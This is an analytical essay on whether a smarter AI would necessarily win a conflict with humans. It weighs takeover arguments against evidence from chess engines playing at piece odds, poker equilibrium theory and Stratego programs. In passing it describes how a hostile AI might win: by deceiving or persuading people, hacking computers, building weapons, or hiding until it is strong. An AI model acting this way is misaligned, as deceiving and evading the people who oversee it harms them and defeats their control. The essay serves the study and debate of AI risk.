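# Would a more capable AI necessarily win a conflict with humans?

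## The claim that the smarter side must win

The case for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) has roughly three steps: companies will build AI systems that think and plan better than people do, some of those systems will pursue goals at odds with human ones, and humans will lose the conflict that follows. Much of the debate concerns the first two steps, particularly when such systems will arrive and whether engineers can control their goals. Writers often support the third step, which assumes that the more capable side must win, with only an analogy, usually to chess.

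The claim's firmest defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that was warning about smarter-than-human AI years before today's AI companies existed. The sixth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is titled *We'd Lose*. Steven Adler gives the simplest version of the claim in his review of the book: "if a superintelligence tries to kill us it will succeed." In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of prediction and steering, at least where there is room to do much better than humans do.

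*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes Yudkowsky and Soares's reasons for thinking the smarter side must win. They argue that an AI could use strategies no human can currently anticipate, because the strategies draw on science that people have not yet worked out. It might also think thousands of times faster than a person, since transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and it could hold more in memory and copy itself in minutes. They compare humanity's position to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military."

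The comparison conveys how lopsided they expect the fight to be, but the modern army beats the cavalry because it has machine guns and tanks. A brilliant general with the equipment of 1825 would have neither. So the comparison fits an AI that has already turned better thinking into better weapons. They also need to show that an AI would get the time and materials to do that. Kraus doubts it, because inventing microscopic self-replicating factories, as the AI in the book's story does, might be hard even for a superhuman system, especially a moderately superhuman one.

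AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, defends a milder version of the claim. It counts any trait that contributes to effective decisions as intelligence, and lists ways a superintelligence could use it: earning money, persuading or deceiving people, breaking into computers, developing weapons, and combining several of these. It concludes that a superintelligence with such strategies "may well put together a winning plan". The site also describes cases without a fight, in which a weak AI might just obey and one roughly as powerful as humanity might make deals.

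### Predicting the result but not the moves

The chess argument is a response to the objection that we have no reason to believe an AI would win if nobody can describe how. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would predict the same next move for either man, whichever looks best to Yudkowsky himself. His belief that Kasparov is stronger is still testable, because it leads him to assign a higher probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

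*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, compares Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's legal moves. Your predictions for each move would be the same for both players, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found one better than any you saw, and your chances have worsened, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one.

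This seems right, and it answers the complaint, since someone can be confident of a result without knowing the steps that lead to it. But the confidence needs a basis, and Yudkowsky is fairly careful to give one. In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he expects to arrive because he knows that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the streets. His expectation also depends on nobody trying to stop the car, a condition he leaves out. Kasparov does have an opponent trying to stop him, but the opponent has the same sixteen pieces, neither player can change the rules, and the forecast can be based on a long record of earlier games, whereas there is no record of wars between AI and humanity.

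The book's introduction also gives the examples of a lottery ticket, which will not win, and an ice cube in a glass of hot water, which will melt. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* picks out this passage as one of the strongest. These predictions are safe because the odds and the physics are known. The examples show that some outcomes are easier to predict than the paths to them, but not whether this is true of a conflict between humans and a more capable AI.

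*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to the book, describes how large the gap has to be. Alice is "instrumentally efficient" relative to Bob, within some domain, if Bob cannot predict any of the ways in which Alice is failing to steer towards her goals. She has to be so much better that when her move looks bad to Bob, he doubts his own analysis. If she were only somewhat better, Bob would still catch some of her blunders. Efficiency does not require omniscience. Very advanced aliens would get the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun wrong, but no human could say whether their estimate was too high or too low.

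This idea is useful because it rules out many careless plans for outwitting a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the superintelligence would win. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give the example of Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion. He is efficient relative to nearly everyone, so an amateur could not find him a better move, but he still makes losing moves against the chess program Stockfish.

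### Cognitive and material advantage

They write that Carlsen would probably also beat anyone short of a chess master after giving up a rook. This example illustrates two kinds of advantage. A *cognitive advantage* is being better at choosing actions that serve one's goals, regardless of the forces, money or machines one has. Carlsen has one over an amateur when both start with a full set of pieces. A *material advantage* is having more people, weapons, territory, computers or other resources, as the amateur does with the extra rook.

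The claim that the smarter side must win is nearly circular if the definition of intelligence includes power. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and being told that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world. Patel adds that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Yudkowsky and Soares run some risk of the same circularity in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, where they define intelligence as predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. If steering well simply means reaching that outcome, the smarter side wins by definition.

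Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to collaborate. One reader of the post replied that thousands of near-identical copies of an AI, all pursuing the same goals, could collaborate among themselves. This is a fair reply, but running thousands of copies takes thousands of times as much computing hardware as running one, so part of their advantage would come from material resources.

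### From choosing better to winning

With the terms separated, the argument looks like this:

1. Intelligence is skill at choosing actions that bring about one's goals.
2. Conflicts offer a huge range of possible actions, and many of the good ones are hard to find.
3. So a side with a large enough cognitive advantage will find plans that the other side neither finds nor foresees.
4. At least one of those plans wins.
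5. So that side wins.

The problem is in the fourth line, which depends on whether a winning strategy exists, while the first three are only about how well a player searches for one. A lone king cannot checkmate, so even the best possible player cannot win with one. In tic-tac-toe, a careful child can hold any opponent to a draw.

The chance that the smarter side wins can be written as $p(c, m, G)$, where $c$ is its cognitive advantage, $m$ is its material disadvantage, and $G$ is everything else about the contest, including the rules, what each side can see, and who else is taking part. "Chooses better" means that $p$ does not fall as $c$ rises if $m$, $G$ and the opponents' conduct stay fixed. "Must win" is a much stronger claim, that $p$ gets close to 1 for every $m$ and every $G$ once $c$ is large enough. The first claim does not imply the second, because $p$ could keep rising with $c$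 but level off at 0.6. Even if some value of $c$ would be enough, the AI that somebody actually builds might not have it.

Grace (2022) identifies the same weakness in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The argument depends on a difference in intelligence eventually outweighing any difference in other starting resources, and Grace writes, "I don't know of reason to think that." Grace also distinguishes two ideas that are often combined. One is that whoever has more control today will have a still larger share tomorrow. The other is that whoever is more intelligent will gain the larger share even against a rival who starts with more control. These ideas imply opposite outcomes for an AI that starts with little control in a world that humans run.

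Proponents do take this into account. AISafety.info says that the abstract argument only matters where the space of strategies is large and complex, and that the real world clearly meets this condition. Arbital's entry makes an exception for domains so simple and closed that humans already know the best play. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the greater the mental gap, the more pieces Carlsen has to give up for a roughly even game. This last point concedes more than it seems to, because if a large enough handicap can even up the game for any given gap, then handicap games can measure how much material an advantage in skill offsets, but chess doesn't support the claim that the more skilled side wins from every starting position.

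### What chess holds fixed

Chess also settles much of $G$ in advance, and four more definitions are needed to say how.

In chess, both players see the whole board. Most conflicts involve *imperfect information*, meaning that at least one party does not know something that affects the outcome and that another party may know, as when a poker player cannot see the other hands. Chess is also a *zero-sum conflict*, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss, so the players have nothing to bargain over. In a *non-zero-sum conflict*, some outcomes are better or worse than others for both sides. For example, a long strike can leave both the company and its workers poorer than a settlement would have.

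An *equilibrium strategy* is a best reply to the other players' strategies, which are also best replies. In rock-paper-scissors, it is to choose among the three at random with equal probability. Against a player who does this, any opponent, however capable, will on average win as often as it loses.

The outcome may also depend on the number of players. Mowshowitz, who agrees with most of the book, says one of the "hard steps" in its extinction story is that a single AI gains a substantial lead over all the others. He grants that the story would look different if similarly capable minds opposed that AI. In a footnote, the AISafety.info article *AI can win a conflict against us* sets aside cases with several powerful misaligned AIs, which might restrain one another or team up against humans. Kraus expects that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time a full superintelligence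 appears, and that some might be willing to resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans would not know how to keep those agents on their side. They may be right, but their argument is about controlling AI systems, and the chess analogy doesn't support it.

### What counts as winning

In chess, a player who delivers checkmate achieves their aim, outscores the opponent and survives at once. In other conflicts, a side can do one of these without the others, and people who argue about whether AI "would win" often mean different things by winning.

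*Defeating the opponent* means leaving it unable to resist, as happens to the cavalry regiment. *Getting one's aim* need not involve a defeat. Mowshowitz uses "win" in this second sense when he says that a superintelligence wins "in the sense that it gets what it wants", with human deaths as a side effect. An AI that got what it wanted through a deal would also have won in this sense, and so might the humans who made the deal.

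A side can *get more than its opponent* and still end up worse off than before the fight. Grace makes the related point that AI systems could well beat humans in zero-sum contests without gaining any more than the humans ever did. *Surviving* is also separate from defeating the opponent. An AI that crippled human society while still depending on human-run power stations and chip factories could defeat its opponent and then stop running. People could also lose control of the world and live on. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be capable of world domination, but agree much less about whether human extinction would follow.

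### "Must", "would probably" and "could"

The claim also comes in different strengths. The line in Adler's review, "it will succeed", allows no exceptions. Mowshowitz would add "probably" before "dies" in the book's title. In a footnote, AISafety.info tries to show only that AIs "could defeat us if they so chose". *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, also argues only that AI could win, and its argument does not require superintelligence. AI systems about as capable as humans might win through a material advantage in numbers and resources.

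A single counterexample refutes the claim that the smarter side must win, and tic-tac-toe is one, because even the smartest player can't beat an opponent who makes no mistakes. Few proponents would defend that claim if it were put to them in those words. The claim that the smarter side would probably win is about the conflict that might actually happen, so weakening it takes evidence about how large the AI's cognitive advantage would be, what it would start with, and who would oppose it. The claim that the AI could win is harder still to refute, because it is true if the AI has even one way to win, and it may be all that the case for caution needs. Kraus thinks the book's confidence is premature but still grants that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

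## How much material a skill advantage can replace

Chess players have long evened up lopsided games by giving odds, which means the stronger player starts without a piece, such as a knight (knight odds) or the queen (queen odds). The *break-even handicap* measures how much material a skill advantage can replace. It is the material disadvantage at which the more skilled side scores 50 per cent, counting a draw as half a point. In the notation used earlier, it is roughly the $m$ at which $p(c, m, G)$ drops to one half.

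Skill has its own scale, the Elo rating. Against an opponent rated $d$ points higher, a player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

This is one half when $d = 0$ and one eleventh when $d = 400$. On the rating scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, a FIDE master has about 2300 points, an international master about 2400 and a grandmaster about 2500 or more.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, a blogger rated about 1100, applied the Elo formula to a game against Stockfish 14, a chess engine with an estimated rating of 3549. The difference is 2,449 points, so the blogger's expected score is about 1 in $10^{2449/400}$, or 1 in 1.3 million. The formula is crude for gaps this large, and titotal suspects that the real chance is even lower, about that of stumbling on a bug in the program.

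### An amateur with an extra queen

In 2023 titotal tested how many extra pieces would close that gap. With an extra queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten and lost the other by blundering the queen away. With two extra bishops, the amateur scored about 50 per cent. With an extra rook, the amateur needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win, a win rate of about 2 per cent. With an extra knight, the amateur lost every game to Stockfish.

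The winning method was to keep everything protected and trade pieces at every chance. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), a full army is worth 39 points and an army without its queen is worth 30, so the full army leads by 30 per cent. Trading off all the bishops and knights makes the count 27 to 18, a lead of 50 per cent. It also leaves Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with. The extra rook helped less because a rook stays in the corner until late in the game. Stockfish in effect played the opening with equal forces, and it had usually erased most of the lead before the rook came out.

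In these results, two bishops made up for about 2,450 Elo points, and a queen for about 2,800. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had argued that an amateur cannot expect to beat a grandmaster and so gains nothing by asking how the game would go. In reply, titotal used the results to point out that an amateur can beat Stockfish with an extra queen, and concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources too large for intelligence to overcome.

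That conclusion still looks largely right, but the estimate of how much material a skill advantage can replace does not. Stockfish is designed for games that start even, and it plays poorly when it starts a queen down.

### Perfect replies and likely replies

Stockfish aims at something close to an equilibrium strategy. If $V(a, r)$ is the value of the position after its move $a$ and the opponent's reply $r$, it looks for the move whose worst case is best:

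$$\max_a \min_r V(a, r)$$

Choosing moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly works very well for a chess engine in an even game. But when the engine is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, and the worst cases are all about equally bad. Its evaluation then barely distinguishes a trap that most humans would fall into from a quiet exchange that removes its remaining chances.

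The alternative is to use an *opponent model*, a prediction of how a particular opponent will play, including the opponent's mistakes. If $q(r \mid a)$ is the predicted probability of each reply, the engine can look for the best average result:

$$\max_a \sum_r q(r \mid a)\, V(a, r)$$

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to develop and run chess programs that play at odds, describes a lost position in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Kaufman, 2024) with two candidate moves. One gives up a rook, and the other is a king move that allows a checkmate so well hidden that a grandmaster might miss it. Both lose against perfect play, but the king move might keep a 1 per cent chance of a win or draw, compared with 0.001 per cent for the rook move. An engine that assumes perfect replies would, if anything, give up the rook, because that delays the mate.

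Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how much this costs. The engine in question, Leela Chess Zero, builds a tree of possible moves and replies and spends most of its effort on the branches that look best for whoever is to move. The longer it searches, the better the replies it expects. Joshi's version searches the engine's own moves in the ordinary way but handles the opponent's differently. Once it has visited a position with the opponent to move a set number of times, it stops revising its view of the replies and samples them in the proportions found so far. The engine can then think harder about its own moves while the imagined opponent stays fallible. At queen odds against a fixed opponent, the two methods won these shares of their games:

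| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, searching more positions made the ordinary engine play worse. The Leela team had already been capping the search for this reason, at about 20,000 positions for knight odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 800 for queen odds. This fits titotal's 2023 observation that Stockfish was still easy to beat at queen odds when it had longer to search.

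It also shows why cognitive advantage differs from computing power. The extra search improved the engine's play against a perfect opponent, but its actual opponent was imperfect. With the opponent model, the same computing power raised its chances of winning a great deal.

### Leela without its pieces

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine whose neural network learned chess by playing against itself. To train its odds versions, according to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the team took an existing strong network and generated between 100,000 and 500,000 games, typically between a Leela network and a network that imitates people, such as Maia. A teammate adds in the same discussion that the two networks never switch colours, so the new network learns to play one side a piece down and to expect human play from the other.

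Engines quickly got better at playing with a material handicap. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 games in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. Marcogio9 (2024) reported in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that a specialised Leela network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, at 15 minutes a player plus 10 seconds a move. Search-contempt then added about 150 Elo points against humans online, according to Joshi's figures.

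In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, played the knight-odds bot at three minutes plus two seconds a move. He planned to play only three games, but after winning the first and losing the next two, he kept playing to try for a second win. He did not get one and lost the match 14 to 2, including ten defeats in a row, as Kaufman reported in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Other players from the world's top fifty had done worse, scoring 4 per cent in 80 games without a win.

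A few weeks later Nakamura tried again with an extra rook and lost 9.5 to 4.5, even though he also moved first in eight of the fourteen games. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, says Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to help him more. Under the Elo formula, the scores of the two matches correspond to deficits of about 340 and 130 points, so having a rook instead of a knight was worth about 200 points to him. The estimate is rough because the matches were short and the bot had somewhat better hardware in the second.

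The event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 is better evidence than blitz games, which test nerves as well as chess skill. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games at rook odds. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and there was prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once on a home computer. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so its score of 22 out of 31 corresponds to a rating of 2321. Many of the players were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their official ratings, which would make the result more impressive.

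In the third test, in March 2026, Leela played without its queen against opponents who played without one knight. The first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games would win $300. After 300 games against strong players at three minutes each, Leela had scored over 86 per cent, and the organisers then added a second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the prize went to Jeffery Xiong, who has a FIDE blitz rating above 2700 and won 20 to 14 after a losing first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. It often played for blocked positions where the human could not see how to win without giving material back.

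An extra queen no longer guarantees a human a win over an engine in blitz chess. Jaan Ehlvest, once the world number five, lost 3 to 1 in three-minute games with that advantage in July 2025, according to Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025), though Ehlvest blamed his own haste. Kaufman reports in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that players below FIDE master level generally cannot win a blitz match at queen odds. The amateur who beat Stockfish nine times out of ten was more than a thousand rating points below that level. The comparison is inexact because titotal gives the engine's thinking time but not the human's.

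Most of these figures come from people who work on the bots. They have an interest in impressive results, but the games took place on Lichess, a public site where anyone can replay them.

### When extra material is worth more

More thinking time helps the side with more material, because that side usually has a winning position already and needs only to avoid mistakes. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the knight-odds bot's Lichess rating at about 3000 in blitz and about 2800 in rapid games, which are slower. The bot had won 178 one-minute games, drawn 2 and lost none. Kaufman, then 78, wrote in December 2025 that with an extra queen he generally lost to the bot at blitz and beat it in slower games.

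The contrast between slow and blitz games was just as sharp at knight odds in January 2025. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight games against Leela with an hour on his clock plus 30 seconds a move, as set out in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Kaufman (2025) wrote in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that Benjamin led 4 to 3 before the last game and could do no worse than tie. Later that week Kaufman gave Leela's blitz record against strong players as 137.5 to 2.5.

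At rook odds, Leela performed at about 2909 in blitz and 2321 in Jerusalem, where games were slower. People play about 500 points better at the slower speed anyway, according to Leela Chess Zero, so the odds account for only about 100 points of the nearly 600-point gap. The longer clock also gave only the human extra thinking time, since Leela moved quickly in both formats. An engine with a good opponent model might make better use of the time, as the jump from 58 to 82 per cent in Joshi's table suggests.

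Christopher Whittington, a veteran chess programmer, objected in the *Queen for Knight challenge* discussion that blitz results prove nothing, because people make silly errors at that speed. Kaufman conceded that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. He estimates that tripling the time on the clock is worth about 200 points to a player like Nakamura, about as much as Nakamura gained from having a rook instead of a knight. But the blitz results still matter for anyone who expects an AI to act much faster than humans can, because a fast conflict would put people under the same kind of pressure.

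A handicap is also worth more to a stronger player. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an international master, 600 to a player rated 1800 and 300 to one rated 1100. For an average eight-year-old it is worth perhaps 50, because children give pieces away so often that one more hardly matters. titotal's father used to beat the young titotal without using a queen, but as an adult titotal beat Stockfish when it played without its queen.

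The amount of skill that material can offset depends on whether the side that holds it knows how to use it. Counting humanity's soldiers and factories therefore would not show how large a cognitive advantage they could offset.

### A limit that moves

The handicaps at which Leela Chess Zero and a human player are evenly matched have changed a lot in two years. The table shows the human rating at which a match at each handicap would be about even, based on the Leela project's early 2024 estimates and its reports on Jerusalem and the 2026 challenge. Lichess ratings tend to be higher than FIDE ratings.

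| Leela plays without | Early 2024, rapid | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| a knight | 2630 FIDE | 2600 FIDE, classical (late 2025) |
| a rook | 2300–2500 FIDE | 2400 FIDE, classical (late 2025) |
| its queen, the human without a knight | 2250 Lichess | 2860 Lichess, blitz (2026) |
| its queen | 1800 Lichess | near international master, blitz (late 2025) |

The figures in the first two rows barely change, even though the later ones are for much slower games, where the bot does worse. The last two rows overstate the progress because they move from rapid to blitz, which is faster.

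There is a limit to how much material skill can replace, because a player who starts with a winning position and never makes a serious mistake will beat any opponent. Lichess scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. By that measure, nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Humans won five games, mostly by finding ways to simplify the position. As the engine's skill grows, its chance of winning should level off at the chance that this particular human can be led into enough errors. No one has shown how close today's bots are to that ceiling. The Stockfish experiment put it far too low, and the next version of Leela may show that current estimates are also too low.

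An estimate of this kind for a conflict with AI would therefore be hard to trust, even if somebody could make one. A capable system that failed with a given handicap one year might succeed with the same handicap the next, even if it gained only a better model of its opponents.

Leela's opponent model came from hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitations of people. An AI would have no such record of wars with humanity, though it might learn a lot about human mistakes from what people have written. Humans could not practise for such a war either, whereas Xiong said his many earlier one-minute games against the queen-odds bots had helped him win the prize.

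Apart from promoting pawns, chess players can't gain new pieces, win over their opponent's or invent better ones. titotal thinks that technology, secrets and betrayal would favour the smarter party in a real conflict, but also that an AI caught early might depend on humans for electricity and servers. Chess players also know when the game has begun. One reader of titotal's post objected that a hostile AI would not reveal itself when it was at its weakest. This is a serious gap in the analogy, because an AI that can wait can choose how large a disadvantage it has when the conflict starts.

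Turn-taking also limits the smarter side, because Leela gets only one move for each of its opponent's, however fast it thinks. The humans often found it fairly easy to draw by repeating moves. A draw didn't help them win the prize, but it would be enough for a side that only needed to survive. Leela's opponents can also see the whole board, so it can't hide any part of a trap.

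## Hidden information and unfamiliar strategies in two-sided games

Poker players can't see each other's cards, which changes what counts as good play. A chess player can look for the best move and play it every time. But if a poker player bets only with strong cards, opponents soon learn to fold. Adding a few bluffs in a fixed pattern doesn't help for long, because opponents can learn that too. The player has to mix bluffs and bets on strong cards at random, in the right proportions.

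*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to show where the proportions come from. A coin lands heads or tails, and only Player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 if it landed heads and costs $0.50 if it landed tails, or let Player 2 guess how it landed. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

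If Player 2 always guesses heads, Player 1 sells on heads, lets Player 2 guess on tails, and makes $0.75 on average. If Player 2 always guesses tails, Player 1 makes $0.25 on average. Player 2 does best by guessing at random, choosing heads a quarter of the time and tails the rest. Whichever way the coin landed, Player 1 can then expect the same amount from selling as from letting Player 2 guess, and makes $0 on average.

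If the two selling prices were swapped, Player 2 would have to guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the rules for guessing would be the same. So Player 2 can't work out the best guess from the guessing stage alone, and has to consider what Player 1 could have got by selling. In chess, by contrast, the position on the board is enough to determine the best move.

### What equilibrium play guarantees

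Player 2's mix is an equilibrium strategy, and in a zero-sum game between two players such a strategy comes with a guarantee. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the players' strategies, including any random choices, and let $u$ be Player 1's average payoff. The minimax theorem states that

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{\sigma_2} u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) = \min_{\sigma_2}\max_{\sigma_1} u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2) = v$$

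The left-hand side is the most Player 1 can secure if Player 2 knows Player 1's strategy and picks the best reply. The middle expression is the lowest payoff Player 2 can hold Player 1 to. Because they are equal, the game has a single value $v$, and an equilibrium strategy earns Player 1 at least $v$ on average against any opponent, however intelligent. This is true even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance, as long as the random choices stay secret. The guarantee does not hold with three or more players.

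It does not guarantee a win, because $v$ can be negative. Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to work through. The deck is a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in 1 unit and gets one card. Player 1 then bets 1 more unit or checks (passes without betting). If Player 1 checks, Player 2 can check or bet 1 unit. A player who faces a bet can call (match it) or fold and lose the unit already put in. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

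Player 2's equilibrium strategy is to bet or call with every king. With a queen, Player 2 checks when possible and calls a bet one time in three. With a jack, Player 2 never calls but bluffs one time in three after a check. Player 1 has many equally good strategies, and the simplest starts with a check every time. If Player 2 then bets, Player 1 calls with a king, folds with a jack, and calls with a queen one time in three. The six possible deals are equally likely:

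| Player 1 | Player 2 | What happens | Player 1's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| jack | queen | both check | −1 |
| jack | king | Player 2 bets, Player 1 folds | −1 |
| queen | jack | Player 2 bluffs a third of the time, Player 1 calls a third of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| queen | king | Player 2 bets, Player 1 calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
| king | jack | Player 2 bluffs a third of the time, Player 1 always calls | +4/3 |
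| king | queen | both check | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, so Player 1 loses 1/18 of a unit per hand. A more intelligent player could not do better in that position against this opponent. The loss comes from the position itself, and two perfect players who alternated positions would break even.

Equilibrium play can also fail to profit from mistakes. Suppose Player 2 never bluffs with the jack. Player 1's equilibrium strategy still loses 1/18 per hand, because it gains with the queen exactly what it loses with the king. If Player 1 had a good model of its opponent, it would stop calling with the queen, since a bet from Player 2 now always means a king, and it would bet every king. It would then win 1/18 per hand. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much it would lose, compared with equilibrium play, to an opponent that knew its weaknesses. Never bluffing has an exploitability of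 2/18, or one ninth of a unit per hand.

But Player 1's new strategy is even more exploitable. If Player 2 notices the change and bets after every check, Player 1 will fold every time and lose a third of a unit per hand overall. Trying to exploit an opponent usually carries this kind of risk.

### How luck thins an edge

Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that their program Libratus beat four professionals who specialise in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and were among the best human players. Over 120,000 hands in January 2017, it won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.

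If one hand has an average result of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the chance of being ahead after $n$ hands is roughly

$$P(\text{ahead}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The edge adds up in proportion to $n$ but luck only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the better player needs a long match. With Libratus's edge, the chances are:

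| Hands played | Ahead, if the standard deviation is 10 big blinds | Ahead, if it is 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 87% |
| 120,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The standard deviation of 10 big blinds is a round assumption. *AIVAT* (2016) reports 25.962 chips over a million hands with a big blind of 2 chips, which is about 13 big blinds.

Luck on this scale makes it hard even to tell who is better. Four professionals beat an earlier program, Claudico, by more than 0.09 big blinds per hand over 80,000 hands, but according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the result was not statistically conclusive. Researchers now use the AIVAT method to estimate how much the cards helped or hurt a player, and subtract it. The poker program DeepStack beat professionals by 0.492 big blinds per hand, give or take 0.220. With the correction, *DeepStack*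 (2017) puts the margin at 0.486, give or take 0.040. In *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, the correction made 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000 uncorrected ones. The correction makes skill easier to measure but doesn't make the better player win more often.

In a conflict fought only once, the value of an edge like Libratus's depends on how many separate gambles the conflict contains. If the outcome depends on one or two, such as whether a surprise attack stays secret, the side with the edge would have hardly better than even odds. It would almost certainly win a conflict made up of thousands of small engagements. Even with the smaller standard deviation, Libratus would have needed about 25,000 hands to have a 99 per cent chance of finishing ahead. A weaker side that understood this would try to decide the conflict in a few large gambles.

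An AI's edge in a conflict might be much larger than Libratus's edge in poker, which was about 1.5 per cent of a standard deviation per hand. With an edge of one standard deviation, a side would win a single round about 84 per cent of the time. Both poker players also started every hand with $20,000, so Libratus could lose everything in one hand and carry on with the next. War is less forgiving, and a side that can't recover from an early disaster may not last long enough for a small edge to add up.

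### Superhuman play with hidden pieces

Libratus aimed for equilibrium play and mostly ignored its opponents' mistakes. No-limit hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, too many to solve, so the program solved a simplified version in advance. When a hand reached its later stages, Libratus worked out a finer strategy for that situation. Dharna, Lu and colleagues recount in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the humans got to see Libratus's hands each night and still lost. This fits the minimax guarantee, since knowing an equilibrium strategy doesn't help an opponent beat it.

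Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag, and each piece's rank stays hidden until that piece fights. Capturing the opponent's flag wins the game. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The best methods for poker need more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows, which made them unusable for Stratego.

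DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the Stratego site Gravon in April 2022. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most of the site's players had left by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they have a reason to stress the limits of DeepNash's record. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer works.

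Their program, Ataraxos, starts with self-play. One neural network arranges the pieces, another moves them, and both adjust towards choices that led to wins. In games with hidden information, this kind of learning can cycle between strategies, as a rock-paper-scissors player might switch to paper to beat rock, then to scissors to beat paper, then back to rock. To reduce this cycling, the designers add *regularisation*, a penalty for moving too far from random play. Both the penalty and the size of the networks' changes start large and shrink during training. When the designers relaxed the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but then its play became predictable, often easy to exploit, and hard to improve further.

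Next, the designers train a belief network on games between copies of the finished player. The network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see, using the pieces recorded in those games as the correct answers.

During a real game, Ataraxos searches before each move. It draws possible arrangements of the enemy pieces from the belief network and tries each candidate move against them, playing up to 40 moves ahead. It averages its ratings of the resulting positions and shifts its move probabilities somewhat towards the better-rated moves. Then it picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. This took about 1.26 seconds a move.

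The search has to stay close to the trained strategy. In one experiment the designers removed the penalty that kept it close, and the program's rating dropped from about 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it had with no search at all. Without the penalty, the search found moves that exploited Ataraxos's own quirks but didn't work against other opponents. Like Leela with too much search at queen odds, it played worse because it was searching for moves against the wrong opponent.

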